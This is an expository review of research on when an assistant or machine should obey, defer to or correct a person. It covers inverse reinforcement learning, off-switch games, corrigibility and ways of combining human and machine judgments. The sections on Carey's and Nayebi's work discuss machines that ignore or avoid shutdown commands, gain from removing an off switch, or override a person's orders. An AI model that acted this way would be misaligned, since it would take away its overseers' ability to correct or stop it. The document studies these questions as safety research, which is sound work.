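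An assistant with an accurate model of how a person turns preferences into choices can learn more about those preferences by observing the person in varied situations. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes earlier work showing that information from several environments reduces the ambiguity about what the person wants. But *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) studies models that include hyperbolic discounting, in which people give extra weight to the near future, and finds that goals can remain ambiguous even with unlimited data. Someone who pays for a gym and rarely goes could be an example, since they may be giving in to impatience that they regret, or they may simply like having the option.

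Information about how a person reached a choice can also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, a poker player with a strong hand who calls when her opponent Bob bets confidently. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his manner that his hand is stronger. The goals are opposites, but combined with these different beliefs they lead to the same call. If Alice were a program, an observer might be able to tell from the code whether it estimates Bob's hand from the cards or from his behaviour, and so which goal it has. For a human Alice, the observer would have to know what the processes in her brain represent, which is hard to work out.

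Outcome data can reveal some mistakes without access to the person's reasoning. Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, studies New York City judges who decided whether to release defendants before trial. A judge who detains someone with a low predicted risk of missing court might be mistaken, might have noticed something in the courtroom, or might put a different value on detention. Rambachan proves that no pattern of decisions can reveal a mistake if every characteristic of a defendant may affect the judge's preferences, or if detained defendants might have behaved in any way at all had they been released.

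Two conditions make a test possible. The researcher assumes that some characteristics, such as a history of missed court dates, affect the judge's estimate of the risk but not the judge's preferences. Courts also assign judges to defendants almost at random, which lets the researcher put an upper limit on how often detained defendants would have missed court if released. Suppose two groups differ only in characteristics that don't affect preferences, and the judge releases one and detains the other. If the released group misses court more often than the upper limit for the detained group, no preferences consistent with the assumption, and no private information, can justify the judge's decisions.

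At least 20% of the judges failed this test. Rambachan then estimated the effect of replacing their decisions with an algorithm's. The test found mistakes in decisions about defendants with very high or very low predicted risk. Replacing only those decisions never did worse than the judges and improved the worst-case result by up to 20%. Replacing all their decisions could lower the worst-case result by up to 25%, depending on how one weighs missed court dates against detention. This is good evidence for narrow correction, although it depends on the assumption about preferences. A judge who thinks that people with a bad record deserve detention, whatever their risk, could fail the test without making a mistake.

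### Missing features and surplus ones

In the model of Milli and colleagues, the machine assumes that a person's preferences depend on a list of features, and the weather is a feature missing from the app's list. In their simulation, they gave the machine fewer features than the 10 that the person cared about. The machine then obeyed less than it should have, and its autonomy advantage could turn negative, meaning the person would have been better off with a machine that always obeyed. When they added irrelevant features instead, the machine obeyed more than it would have with the right list, but its advantage was still positive and approached the maximum.

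The asymmetry arises because a machine with too few features treats whatever it can't explain as noise and corrects it, while a machine with too many can explain more orders and so obeys more often. Its weights on irrelevant features also shrink towards zero as orders accumulate. If the app had a weight for "route B in the rain", it would soon learn to take B on wet mornings. If the weather turned out not to matter, the extra weight would only make learning slower. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring towards a longer list of features. That reduces the problem but can't remove it, since, as *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, features inevitably miss some of what people care about.

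A wrong noise level can do less damage. If a machine uses the maximum likelihood estimate and assumes twice the true β, all its estimated weights double, but the ranking of the options stays the same, so the machine acts as it would with the right β (Theorem 5). A wrong β can change what the best machine of Theorem 1 does, because β determines how much the person's orders count against the machine's prior. Suppose the app starts with odds of 9 to 1 for route A, and the person wants B and keeps ordering it. If the app correctly assumes that the person is right 80% of the time, it switches to B at the second order. If it assumes 60%, it switches only at the sixth.

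Milli and colleagues also propose a test that a machine can run on itself. The machine obeys the first several orders, ten in their simulation, and for each one checks whether it would have obeyed if that order had been the only one it had received. A maximum likelihood machine should nearly always pass, because it obeys any first order that some set of weights can justify. If it often fails, its list of features is probably too short, so it obeys from then on. In the simulation, this machine did better than one without the test when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

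The test would catch the heating system, whose model has no preference that would justify an order for 20 degrees, but it would miss the rain case, because some preference justifies an order for A and another justifies an order for B. The app therefore passes the test every morning and then starts overriding the person's orders. The test checks each order separately, and the orders for B look wrong only when compared with the orders for A. Checking when the orders for B occur might work better, since rain comes in spells and independent mistakes do not.

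Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives another case in which the test fails. A person always picks the better of two actions, but the machine gives both the same label and, when it acts, always carries out the worse one. It passes the test because it predicts the person's choices perfectly, but it then does harm at every step, and it never shuts down when shutting down is the better action.

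### How often a correcting machine may be wrong

The subscription example shows how much error a correcting machine can afford. The person decides every case and errs 10% of the time. In 20% of cases the machine has a decisive usage log, and it imposes the log's answer whenever the person decided otherwise. Suppose the log is misleading in a share q of those cases, perhaps because the person keeps a service they never open for a relative who visits in summer. Each wrong result costs 10, so the average gain from correction is:

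0.2 × 10 × (0.1 − q) = 0.2 − 2q

Correction helps only if q is below the person's own error rate of 10%, whatever c is. So a person who finds decisions exhausting has no more reason to accept bad corrections than anyone else.

The machine's error rate q covers all the cases it settles, including those where it agrees with the person. The error rate is much higher among the decisions it reverses. If q is 5% and the machine's errors are independent of the person's, it wrongly reverses 4.5% of the cases it settles and rightly reverses 9.5%. About a third of its reversals are wrong, yet it still helps on balance. At the break-even point of q = 10%, half of them are wrong. Judging the machine by complaints could therefore lead someone to switch it off too early. Someone could also keep a harmful machine because its 88% accuracy over all the cases it settles sounds good, even though the person's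 accuracy is 90%.

The limit also falls as people get better. For someone who errs 1% of the time, a machine that is wrong in 2% of the cases it settles does harm. A machine with an accurate estimate of its own q could stop at the right point, but one that is missing a feature will usually underestimate q.

### Reading too little or too much into an action

A machine can also misjudge what a person meant to convey by an action. Once Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's block-building robot was more than two-thirds sure of shape B, it completed B whatever the person did, because it treated each of the person's moves only as a step in building.

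The problem arises whenever every good move towards the true goal is also a good move towards another goal. Suppose k moves are best for A, and m moves are best for B, including all k of those. If the robot's prior for A is b and it sees one of the shared moves, its new belief in A is:

m·b / (m·b + k·(1 − b))

This stays below one half if b is below k/(k + m). In the example, k = 1 and m = 2, so the limit is 1/3. Assuming the person is more rational doesn't help, because a perfectly rational person who wanted B could have made the same move.

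Lazarski and Fernández Fisac instead propose a "pragmatic" robot, which treats each of the person's moves as a deliberate signal. It takes a block on the side to mean that the person wants A, because someone who wants B has a reason to put the block on top. If that person expects a literal robot that occasionally makes mistakes, putting the block on top leaves such a robot surer that they want B and less likely to spoil it.

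The reason can be very slight. Suppose b is 0.1, each correct block is worth 1 and each wrong one −1, and the person expects a robot with a β of 1. Someone who wants B then gains only 0.2 by choosing the top. The pragmatic robot will switch to A only if such people respond to that difference at least 89% of the time. The proof that any goal can be communicated assumes people rational enough to act on any difference, however small. It also requires a separate signal for every possible goal, without any loss in task performance, so it can't apply with three goals and only two available moves.

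Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, had already warned about robots of this kind. They prove that a pragmatic robot paired with a person who is just doing the task never does better than a literal robot paired with a person who is trying to teach. Their argument starts with a literal robot and a person who is just doing the task. If the person starts teaching, the result cannot get worse, because they are adapting to this robot. If instead the robot becomes pragmatic and the person doesn't change, the result cannot improve, because the literal robot was already the best response to that person.

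The table shows how much worse the results are in the blocks example, measured by the share of people who get the shape they want. It assumes that 10% of people want A, that the robot knows this, and that people who aren't signalling choose evenly between equally good moves.

| | Person signals the goal | Person just builds |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 90% | 90% |
| Pragmatic robot | 100% | 55% |

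The pragmatic robot fails half the people who want B and aren't thinking about signals, because they put the block on the side half the time. It does better overall only if at least 78% of people are signalling.

Milli and Dragan tested their result on data from 60 people who moved through a grid with coloured tiles, some of which lost them points. In half the conditions, people had a reason to teach, because they knew that a learner would see their route and that they would earn a bonus for the learner's score. Robots then inferred from the routes which colours were dangerous. As the proof predicts, pragmatic robots did worse with people who weren't teaching than literal robots did with people who were. More surprisingly, literal robots did at least as well as pragmatic ones even when people were trying to teach. The difference was not significant, but the pragmatic robots had the advantage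 of a model of teaching that other researchers had fitted to these same people. Milli and Dragan found some evidence that this happened because people vary in how much they teach, but letting the robot estimate this for each person made no difference.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot gives people more control, even if its model of them is wrong, because it responds more to what they do. The blocks example partly supports this. If the robot still believes that 10% of people want A but 50% do, the literal robot is right for 50% of people and the pragmatic robot is right for 75%, even if nobody is signalling. The pragmatic robot is right more often whenever more than a third of people want A. So the better choice depends on whether the robot is more likely to be wrong about what people want or about how they communicate it, and a designer may not know which. Giving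 people an explicit way to say "stop" or "the other shape" avoids the choice, provided that the robot obeys.

### Obedience that does not need a correct model

Carey argues that a machine should obey a shutdown command even if its model is wrong, because a shutdown button is meant for such cases. In Carey's example, the person's payoff depends on a number θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability and which only the person knows. A risky action yields 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. A safe action always yields 1. In 10% of machines, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus, so the machine calculates that the risky action yields 2 if θ is 0 and 54 if θ is 1. Such a machine takes the risky action whatever the person orders. Even with the best possible orders, the average payoff over all machines is −1.05.

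A shutdown command doesn't help if the machine decides whether to obey it, because a faulty machine calculates no gain from shutting down. But if the programmers hard-code the machine to obey it, the person can order the safe action and shut down any machine that starts on the risky one. Working machines then yield 1 and faulty ones 0, for an average of 0.9.

This fails again if the machine can avoid the situation in which the button works. Rewarding it for shutting down makes even a working machine switch itself off. Carey also tries compensating the machine for the loss it expects from shutting down. That works if avoiding the button leaves the machine slightly worse off, but fails if the machine gains even a little from avoiding it, for instance by using the button's parts for something else. Carey concludes that designers should aim for a small shutdown module that is simple enough to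 verify rigorously, can override everything else, and gives the machine no incentive to remove it. Carey leaves open how to build one.

The example works only if the machine is certain that its formula is right. If the faulty machine gave even a 1% probability to the correct formula, it would obey an order to take the safe action, because under its own formula such an order could only be a slip, and the people in Carey's example slip less than 1% of the time. One could therefore read the example as an argument for more doubt rather than for hard-coding. Carey answers that a designer would have to make the machine uncertain about everything that could matter, and that exact reasoning over so many possibilities is intractable. As the rain example shows, a designer can easily leave out something ordinary.

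### Putting deference first

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) builds deference into the values of a "corrigible" machine, meaning one that accepts correction and shutdown. The machine has five separate scores: for waiting for the person's approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task well. It maximises a weighted sum of these scores, with weights far enough apart that success at the task can never make up for a failure to wait.

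In the subscription example, where task values range from −10 to 10, weights of 43, 23, 22, 21 and 1 satisfy Nayebi's conditions. The machine scores +1 for waiting and −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off. This score has the largest weight, so waiting gains the machine 2 × 43 = 86, while the task can make a difference of at most 20. The machine therefore always waits, whatever it believes about the action and however unreliable the person is. This avoids the failures that Neth found in the off-switch game, where a bad prior can lead a machine to act without asking.

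A corrigible machine may still do the person no good. Nayebi proves that corrigibility and benefit to the person are independent, meaning neither implies the other. If the action is worth −2, shutting down is worth −1, and the person approves everything, a fully corrigible machine waits for approval and then always takes the action, which yields −2. If the action is instead always worth slightly more than 0 and shutting down is worth 0, a machine that disables its off switch and acts at once benefits the person, though it is not corrigible at all.

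Nayebi adds two conditions to guarantee a benefit. The person must be vigilant, meaning that they stop the action whenever shutting down has the higher expected value given what they know. Shutting down must also be worth at least 0 on average. The machine's expected value is then at least 0, which is a low standard because the person in the subscription example already earns 5 − c alone. A machine that waits for approval of every cancellation also yields 5 − c if judging a proposal takes as much effort as deciding, so it protects the person from the machine's mistakes but not from their own.

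The design also relies on the machine scoring its own behaviour correctly. Nayebi shows that when the machine has to learn the five scores, the probability of a failure grows at most in proportion to the error in the learned scores. But this bound assumes that the error is small in every possible situation. A machine that mistook acting for waiting, like Carey's machine with the merged actions, would violate that assumption. For tasks with many steps, the guarantee of benefit is even weaker, because it holds only if every safe step yields the highest possible task value. The useful part is the result on deference, which suits decisions where a wrong action by the machine would be much worse than a wrong decision by the person.

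### Choosing for oneself

A machine that correctly identifies every mistake can still do harm by fixing them, because people often want to make their own decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that if we ignore this, the argument for disobedient machines implies that an irrational person's preferences are best served by a machine that stops letting that person decide. Under their definition, a machine that could make someone perfectly rational but doesn't is also overriding that person's preferences. They acknowledge that their framework doesn't yet capture self-determination.

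One way to account for a person's wish to make their own decisions is to treat it as another preference. Let v be the value the person places on making a decision themselves, in the same units as the outcome. If they lose v only when the machine reverses a decision, the gain from perfect correction in the subscription example falls from 0.2 to 0.02 × (10 − v), which is positive when v is below 10. If v is above 10, the person would rather live with the wrong result than have the machine change it, so by the definition used throughout, reversing their choice would not be correcting a mistake.

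Some people may mind that the machine can reverse their decisions, even if it rarely does. If they lose an amount v on every decision because of this, the gain falls from 0.2 to 0.2 − v, and it disappears when v reaches 0.2.

If the log is decisive and the assistant acts without asking, taking over a case from this person is worth 1 + c − v, where c is the effort saved and v is the value they place on deciding for themselves. If c is 1 and v is 3, the total is −1, so the assistant should leave the decision to them, even though it would choose better and save them the effort. Few people would put v that high for a subscription, but many would for a choice of career or a vote.

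The machine can't infer v, the value a person places on deciding for themselves, from the orders they give, because they made all of those choices themselves. It needs evidence from choices about the machine, such as whether someone turns correction off or undoes a reversal. But that evidence is ambiguous. Someone may undo a reversal because the machine was wrong, because it was right but unwelcome, or because they are making the same mistake again. If the machine treats the choice to turn correction off as another mistake to correct, the person loses their only way to show how much they value deciding for themselves. A designer can prevent this by having the machine obey that choice whatever its model implies.

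## When person and machine know different things

In the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the person knows exactly what the machine's action is worth. In practice, they may know only part of this. Someone may know how much they would miss a subscription, while the machine has information that the provider is about to double the price. Even a person who reasons perfectly can then block a good action or approve a bad one, because they lack the machine's information. To isolate this problem, we again assume that taking up the person's attention has no drawback.

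### Acting without waiting for a rational person

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the person and the machine separate observations of the world. As before, the machine can act, switch itself off or wait for the person's decision, and both receive the same payoff. The person is rational, meaning they choose whatever has the highest expected value given what they know.

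In the paper's main example, someone wants to delete some files. Their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, with equal probability, and only they know which. The machine has code that works on just one of the versions, again with equal probability, and only the machine knows which. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth:

| | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
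| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 (crash) |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 (harmless failure) | +5 |

If the machine always waits, the person has to judge by the version alone. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so they refuse. On version 2.0, it is worth +2, so they approve. The average payoff is 1.

The pair does better if the machine runs the code for 1.0 immediately and waits for the person's approval only when it has the code for 2.0. The code for 1.0 then earns 1 on average, and the code for 2.0 earns 2.5 because the person approves it only where it works, so the overall average is 1.75. If the machine also waited with the code for 1.0, the person would block it on the computer where it works and approve it on the one where it fails.

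Garber and colleagues also show that the machine can always wait without loss if its observation adds nothing to what the person has already observed. The original off-switch game is one such case. The machine never needs to wait if the person's observation adds nothing to its own. Whoever has all of the other's relevant information can make any decision the pair could have made together, even if neither knows everything about the situation.

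Communication can create the same conditions. If the machine could tell the person which code it has, the person could make every decision and the pair would earn 2, the most possible. The pair would also earn 2 if the person reported the version and the machine decided. An assistant that can explain everything relevant can defer to the person without loss. Such an explanation is much harder to give when the machine has just read a large codebase than when one word is enough.

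### More information helps the pair but can reduce deference

Garber and colleagues prove that if the person and the machine use the best possible pair of strategies, giving either of them more information never lowers their expected payoff. Neither does letting them exchange more messages, since they can always ignore the extra ones. This extends the theorem on free information from one decision-maker to a team.

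No such rule holds for how often the machine waits. In a variant of the file example, the computer runs version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, with equal probability, and the machine has code A or code B:

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the person sees only the first digit of the version number, the machine does best to wait for approval with either code. The person approves if the version is 2.0 and refuses otherwise, for an average payoff of 1. If the person sees the whole version number, the machine does best to run code A without asking and wait for approval only with code B. The average payoff rises to 4/3, although the machine consults the person less often when the person knows more.

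The person's extra knowledge helps with code B and hurts with code A. On 1.1 they now approve, which is right for B but loses 2 with A. On 1.0 they still refuse because B would crash, so they miss the gain of 1 with A. If the machine kept waiting with both codes, the average payoff would be 7/6, better than before but worse than 4/3.

A machine with less information may defer less often, and giving a machine one more message to choose from may change it from always deferring to almost never deferring. So a designer who wants a machine to defer can't rely on informing the person better.

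Garber and colleagues argue that less deference can do harm even when it raises the person's payoff in the model, because that payoff may leave out some of what the person cares about. In that case, an unused off switch is a real loss. They say they don't know how often examples like these arise outside the model.

### What a person can learn from being asked

In the file-deletion example, the machine waits only when it has the code for 2.0, so the person can infer from its question which code it has. People may miss this. Garber and colleagues prove that finding the best pair of strategies is computationally intractable in general, and they cite experiments in which people reasoned only a step or two about what others would do. They therefore also consider a person who ignores what the machine's question implies. Giving this person better information can make the pair worse off.

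To see how, change the payoffs of the last example:

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +2 | −9 |
| 1.1 | +10 | −5 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Code A always works, so the machine runs it and asks only about code B. A person who sees only the first digit approves on 2.0 and refuses on 1.0 and 1.1, where running unknown code is worth −0.5 on average. The average payoff is 3.

A person who sees the whole version number calculates that the code is worth +2.5 on average on 1.1, so they approve it. But code A raises that average, and the machine never asks about code A. Since this person would approve code B on 1.1 and lose 5, the machine does better to switch itself off whenever it has code B, and the average payoff falls to 2.5. If the person understood that the machine asks only when it has code B, they would refuse on 1.1 and the average payoff would return to 3.

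The warehouse operator in Tong's game, who may treat a robot's request as routine, makes the same error. When review is free, such an operator checks the action only if they already believe the chance of a hazard is above 34%.

### A fixed rule can do worse than either party

So far, either the person or the machine has made the final decision. A fixed rule could make it instead, using each one's estimate of the probability that cancelling a subscription is right. The rule might follow the more confident estimate, or average the two and cancel if the result is above 50%.

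Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that such rules come with almost no guarantee. They assume that both parties are calibrated, so that cancelling is right in 75% of the cases to which a party gives a probability of 75%. They call a rule reliable if it is right at least as often as the less accurate party in every possible situation with calibrated parties. Even this low standard rules out nearly everything. A reliable rule must follow the same party in every case, except where another party gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1. (If the favoured party says exactly 50%, the rule must also break the tie the same way each time.)

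Suppose Ana and Ben each have 100 subscriptions and a machine. Each person and each machine always gives a probability of either 75% or 20%. When a person and their machine disagree, the person gives the higher probability half the time.

| Probabilities given | Subscriptions | Ana should cancel | Ben should cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 75% | 30 | 21 | 29 |
| One 75%, the other 20% | 20 | 18 | 2 |
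| Both 20% | 50 | 3 | 11 |

Ana, Ben and the two machines each put the chance that cancelling is right at 75% in 40 cases and at 20% in the other 60. Cancelling is right in 30 of the 40 and 12 of the 60, so all four are calibrated. Any of them deciding alone would be right in 78 of the 100 cases.

If Ana and her machine always choose the answer given with more confidence, they keep the subscription whenever they disagree, because the answer to keep it comes with 80% confidence and the answer to cancel with only 75%. Keeping it is right in 2 of the 20 disagreements, so this rule is right only 70 times in total, which is worse than Ana or the machine alone. Averaging their probabilities leads to the same decisions, because it gives a 47.5% chance that cancelling is right.

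Ana would do much better by cancelling whenever either party favours it. She would then be right 86 times. For Ben, that rule is right only 70 times, while following the more confident party is right 86 times. The probabilities alone can't show which rule to use, because the same combinations of numbers occur equally often for Ana and Ben.

A similar proof works for any rule that doesn't always follow one party. Such a rule must overrule the person in some cases and the machine in others. For each party, Peng and colleagues construct a situation in which the rule does worse than that party and no better than the other. Mixing the two situations produces a third in which the rule does worse than both parties.

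The theorem concerns guarantees, so a rule without the guarantee may still work well in most real situations. The theorem also applies only to yes-or-no decisions scored by how often they are right. When the parties make forecasts scored by squared error, averaging never does worse than the less accurate party. For Ana, averaging lowers the mean squared error from 0.171 to 0.156, even though it makes her decisions worse. An assistant that improves someone's forecasts may therefore lead them to worse choices.

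### Correcting only obvious errors

The theorem's exception allows a limited kind of correction. If a calibrated party gives a probability of 0 or 1, nothing the other party knows could change the answer. One party can therefore make the decisions by default, with the other overruling it only when certain. Peng and colleagues suggest this as a safe way for people and machines to work together. The decisive usage log in the earlier subscription example fits this arrangement if it is never wrong.

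Correcting a person only when the machine is highly confident doesn't guarantee better results than the person would get alone. Suppose a calibrated machine has 95% confidence in each of 1,000 answers, and the person disagrees with 50 of them. About 50 of the machine's answers will be wrong, and if those are the ones the person disagrees with, which is possible, every correction will be a mistake.

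However, wrong corrections can do less damage overall as the machine's confidence rises. A calibrated machine that corrects the person only when it is at least 99% sure is wrong in at most 1% of the cases it corrects. Its corrections help on balance if the person would have been wrong in more than 1% of those cases. A designer who knows roughly how often the person errs in such cases can therefore let the machine make corrections when it is less than certain.

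*Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) applies a similar approach to lists of possible answers, such as diagnoses. Its method is designed to add right answers the person missed while avoiding dropping those they listed. The best lists come from using two thresholds, one for answers the person proposed and another for answers they left out.

### What data on joint errors add

Ten past disagreements with known outcomes would probably be enough to show whether someone is in Ana's position or Ben's, because cancelling is right in 90% of her disagreements and 10% of his. Peng and colleagues identify this kind of evidence, about how both parties' predictions relate to the outcome, as one way to avoid their theorem's conclusion. The other is for the two parties to make errors independently, as in the classical argument for majority votes by juries. But people and machines often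 use the same evidence, so designers can't usually count on independence.

Outcomes may also be expensive to observe. A scientist can ask a language model to predict the results of a thousand experiments, but has to run the experiments to find out whether the predictions were right. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) ask how little a person can know about a machine and still be sure of benefiting from it. In their main model, the person and the machine each estimate a number with normally distributed errors, and their estimates are scored by squared error. The person doesn't know exactly how closely the machine's estimates follow the truth.

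If the person knew this, almost any new information from the machine would help. Without it, a guarantee depends on three quantities. Let δ be the smallest covariance between the machine's estimate and the truth that the person considers possible, γ the largest possible covariance between the two parties' errors, and s the share of the variance in the person's own estimates that is noise. Some fixed weight on the machine's estimate is then sure to improve on the person alone exactly when:

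γ < δ × s

If the person's and the machine's errors are independent or tend to go in opposite directions, γ is at most 0, so any machine with a minimum level of accuracy meets the condition for a guarantee. If their errors tend to coincide, the machine may agree with the person only because it makes the same mistake. A guarantee then requires a more accurate machine or a less accurate person.

For example, suppose the person's mean squared error is 1, half the variance in their estimates is noise, δ is 1 and the machine's estimates have a variance of 2. Byun and Wilder's formula guarantees an error reduction of 12.5% if the person's and the machine's errors are unrelated. The guaranteed reduction falls to 2% when γ is 0.3, a correlation of about 0.35, and disappears when γ is 0.5.

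Byun and Wilder compared predictions by people and language models on forecasting and social-science questions and found that their errors were positively correlated. Telling the model to focus on factors that others might have missed reduced the correlation but didn't consistently remove it. Someone who consults a language model about a forecast should therefore not treat its agreement as a fully independent opinion.

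Two related papers describe limits that remain when more is known about both the person and the machine. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) uses the higher standard of beating both, and proves that no way of combining their judgments can meet it once their errors are correlated above a critical level. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) proves that even the best combination of a person's prediction and a machine's forecast may not be calibrated to everything the person knew.

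### Added information minus misuse

In most real cases, the person sees the machine's advice and combines it with their own judgement informally. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, divide the result into two parts:

benefit over the human alone = value of the machine's added information − loss from misusing it

The value of the added information is how much a perfect reasoner with the person's knowledge would improve by also seeing the advice. The loss from misuse is the average distance between that reasoner's decisions and the person's. The formula is exact for squared error and other scores in the same family, including the logarithmic score for probabilities. The value of the added information can't be negative, so advice harms a person only when the loss from misuse exceeds that value.

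A machine can add a lot of information even if it is of little use alone. Suppose one person in 1,000 has a disease. A doctor and a machine each flag 70% of those who have it and 1% of those who don't, and their errors are independent. After one flag, the probability of disease is 6.5%, which may be too low to justify treatment. If both flag the patient, it is 83%. Conversely, an accurate machine that reads the same X-ray as an expert may add almost nothing.

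Amin and colleagues study one kind of misuse in detail, in which people count evidence twice because they treat the machine's advice as independent when it partly rests on evidence they already have. A doctor might lower their estimate of a risk because of a test result, then lower it again because of machine advice that reflects the same result.

The harm depends on the overlap, the share of the machine's evidence that the person already has. If the overlap is below one half, the advice always helps on average, even if the person ignores the overlap. If it is above one half, a weak machine makes the person's estimates worse, and only a strong enough machine improves them.

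The table uses their formulas for an overlap of two thirds. Precision, a measure of the quality of evidence, is 1 divided by the variance of the evidence's error. The person's evidence and what everyone knew at the start each have a precision of 1. The other figures are percentages of the person's mean squared error when deciding alone.

| Precision of the machine's evidence | Added information | Loss from misuse | Benefit to the person | Error of the machine alone |
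|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 4.0 | −2.1 | 154 |
| 1.0 | 9.1 | 5.4 | +3.7 | 100 |
| 1.4 | 17.1 | 8.2 | +8.9 | 83 |

The machine's advice starts to help the person when its precision reaches about 0.67. Above about 1.11, the machine does better alone than the person does with its advice. In the last row, a person who allowed for the overlap between what they and the machine know would do slightly better than the machine alone, so the only reason to leave the person out is that they misuse the advice.

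Amin and colleagues conclude that automation is inevitable as machines improve, unless people get better at using advice. Even their own model doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because the machine's precision stops rising once it has used all the evidence it can access. If important evidence is available only to the person, such as how a patient looks and moves, the machine may never do better alone.

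### A helper that makes different mistakes

Amin and colleagues, like Byun and Wilder, recommend training machines to supply what people miss, which conflicts with training them to agree with people. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) proves that, when people are sometimes wrong, a single model generally can't be the best both at agreeing with them in some cases and at making up for their weaknesses in others. It proposes using a separate model for each job.

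*Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) shows that a machine can help a person more when its preferences differ from theirs than when they match. The machine narrows a list of options, and the person chooses from what is left. In the paper's example, Alice is choosing among three routes. Alone, she takes the best one 90% of the time and otherwise mistakes the second-best for it, but she never confuses the best with the worst. If a navigation app ranked the routes as she does and showed her its top two, she would still err 10% of the time. If the app instead ranked her worst route second, it would show her the best and the worst, and she would always choose correctly.

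Song and colleagues prove that only certain disagreements between person and machine help. Suppose two machines are identical except that one reverses the order of two options. The reversal helps if those are the options the person values least, and hurts if one of them is the person's favourite. When only the favourite has any value, the best ranking puts it first and all the others in reverse order, which makes the person's choice as easy as possible. For options in between, a reversal tends to hurt if the person chooses very noisily or if both options are near the top.

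The app doesn't need different goals from Alice's to help her in this way. An assistant with exactly her goals, and information about which routes she confuses, would show her the same two routes. The result counts against machines that copy a person's ranking, but it doesn't weaken the case for a shared goal.

Hiding a route is also risky when one machine serves many people, because anyone whose favourite is hidden will do worse than they would alone. Song and colleagues find that the list with the greatest total benefit can leave a minority worse off in this way, and that a little randomness in what the machine shows can sometimes make everyone better off.

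### Confidence that a person can use

Machines often display a confidence level so that people know when to trust them. A natural way to use it is to become more willing to say yes as either one's own confidence or the machine's rises. That works only if a yes is at least as likely to be right when both confidence levels are higher. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, call this property alignment. The two confidence levels don't have to be equal.

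Ana's machine is calibrated but not aligned with her. When both estimates are 75%, cancelling is right 70% of the time, but when one is 75% and the other is 20%, cancelling is right 90% of the time. Alignment would limit the damage from a fixed rule, but the rule could still do worse than either party alone. Suppose Ana should cancel in 23 of the 30 cases where both estimates are 75%, 14 of the 20 where they differ, and 5 of the 50 where both are 20%. Ana and the machine are then calibrated and aligned, but following the more confident one is right in only 74 of the 100 cases, compared with 78 for either alone.

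Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez used a card game with 703 people to test the effect of alignment. In each round, a participant saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black. They then saw a calibrated machine's probability that the card was red and could change their guess. Three groups of about 100 people used the same machine, and the researchers varied alignment by biasing which cards each group saw. In the least aligned group, people tended to see too few red cards when the pile was redder than the machine's probability implied, and too many when it was less red.

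People whose first guess was wrong switched to the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often in the two better-aligned groups than in the least aligned group. A fourth group saw cards with the same bias as the least aligned group's cards, but the researchers used data from 302 of the participants to adjust the machine's numbers and improve alignment. This adjustment raised the share of best final guesses by about 2 percentage points. The evidence for that gain was strong when the first guess was right but weak when it was wrong.

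The 2-point gain is the better estimate of what a designer could achieve by adjusting a machine's stated confidence, because nothing else differed between those two groups. The 15-point difference also reflects the different cards that people saw. The researchers' theory doesn't explain that larger difference well. They calculated that people who made the best use of both confidence levels, while trusting higher ones more, could have been about equally accurate in every group.

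## How people change when a machine checks them

The earlier calculations of the gains from correction assume that people decide just as well when a machine checks them as when it doesn't. But people may take less care because they expect the machine to catch their mistakes, or more care because being corrected is embarrassing. They may also start making different mistakes.

### How much extra error the gain can absorb

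In the subscription example, the person errs 10% of the time and a usage log settles 20% of cases. A machine that corrects every mistake in those cases removes a fifth of the person's mistakes, so 8% of final decisions are wrong. Suppose that knowing about the machine raises the person's error rate to e. If the machine still removes a fifth of the mistakes, the share of final decisions that are wrong is 0.8e. This equals the original 10% when e = 0.1/0.8 = 12.5%. Above that rate, the final decisions are less accurate than the person's were without the machine, even though every correction is right.

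If a person working alone errs at rate E and a machine corrects a share η of mistakes, the person does better with the machine as long as their error rate before correction stays below E/(1 − η). For example, if the person alone errs 10% of the time and the machine corrects half of all mistakes, the person's error rate before correction could double to 20% before the gain in accuracy disappeared.

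The 12.5% figure assumes that the extra mistakes fall evenly across cases. The break-even rate drops to 12% if they all fall in cases the machine can't check against the log. If they all fall in cases it can check, the machine corrects every one and the results are no worse. Someone who knew which cases those were could safely relax on them.

### When easing off is worthwhile

Someone who takes less care also saves effort. Suppose deciding faster would raise a person's error rate from 10% to 15%. Alone, they would lose 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 per decision through the extra mistakes. If the machine corrected a fifth of those mistakes, they would lose 0.4. If deciding faster saves effort worth 0.45, the person does best to take full care when alone and to decide faster when working with the machine.

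With the machine, 12% of results are then wrong, compared with 10% for the person alone. The person loses 0.2 per decision through lower accuracy but saves 0.45 in effort, so they are 0.25 better off than alone. This would look like a failure in a study that measured only accuracy.

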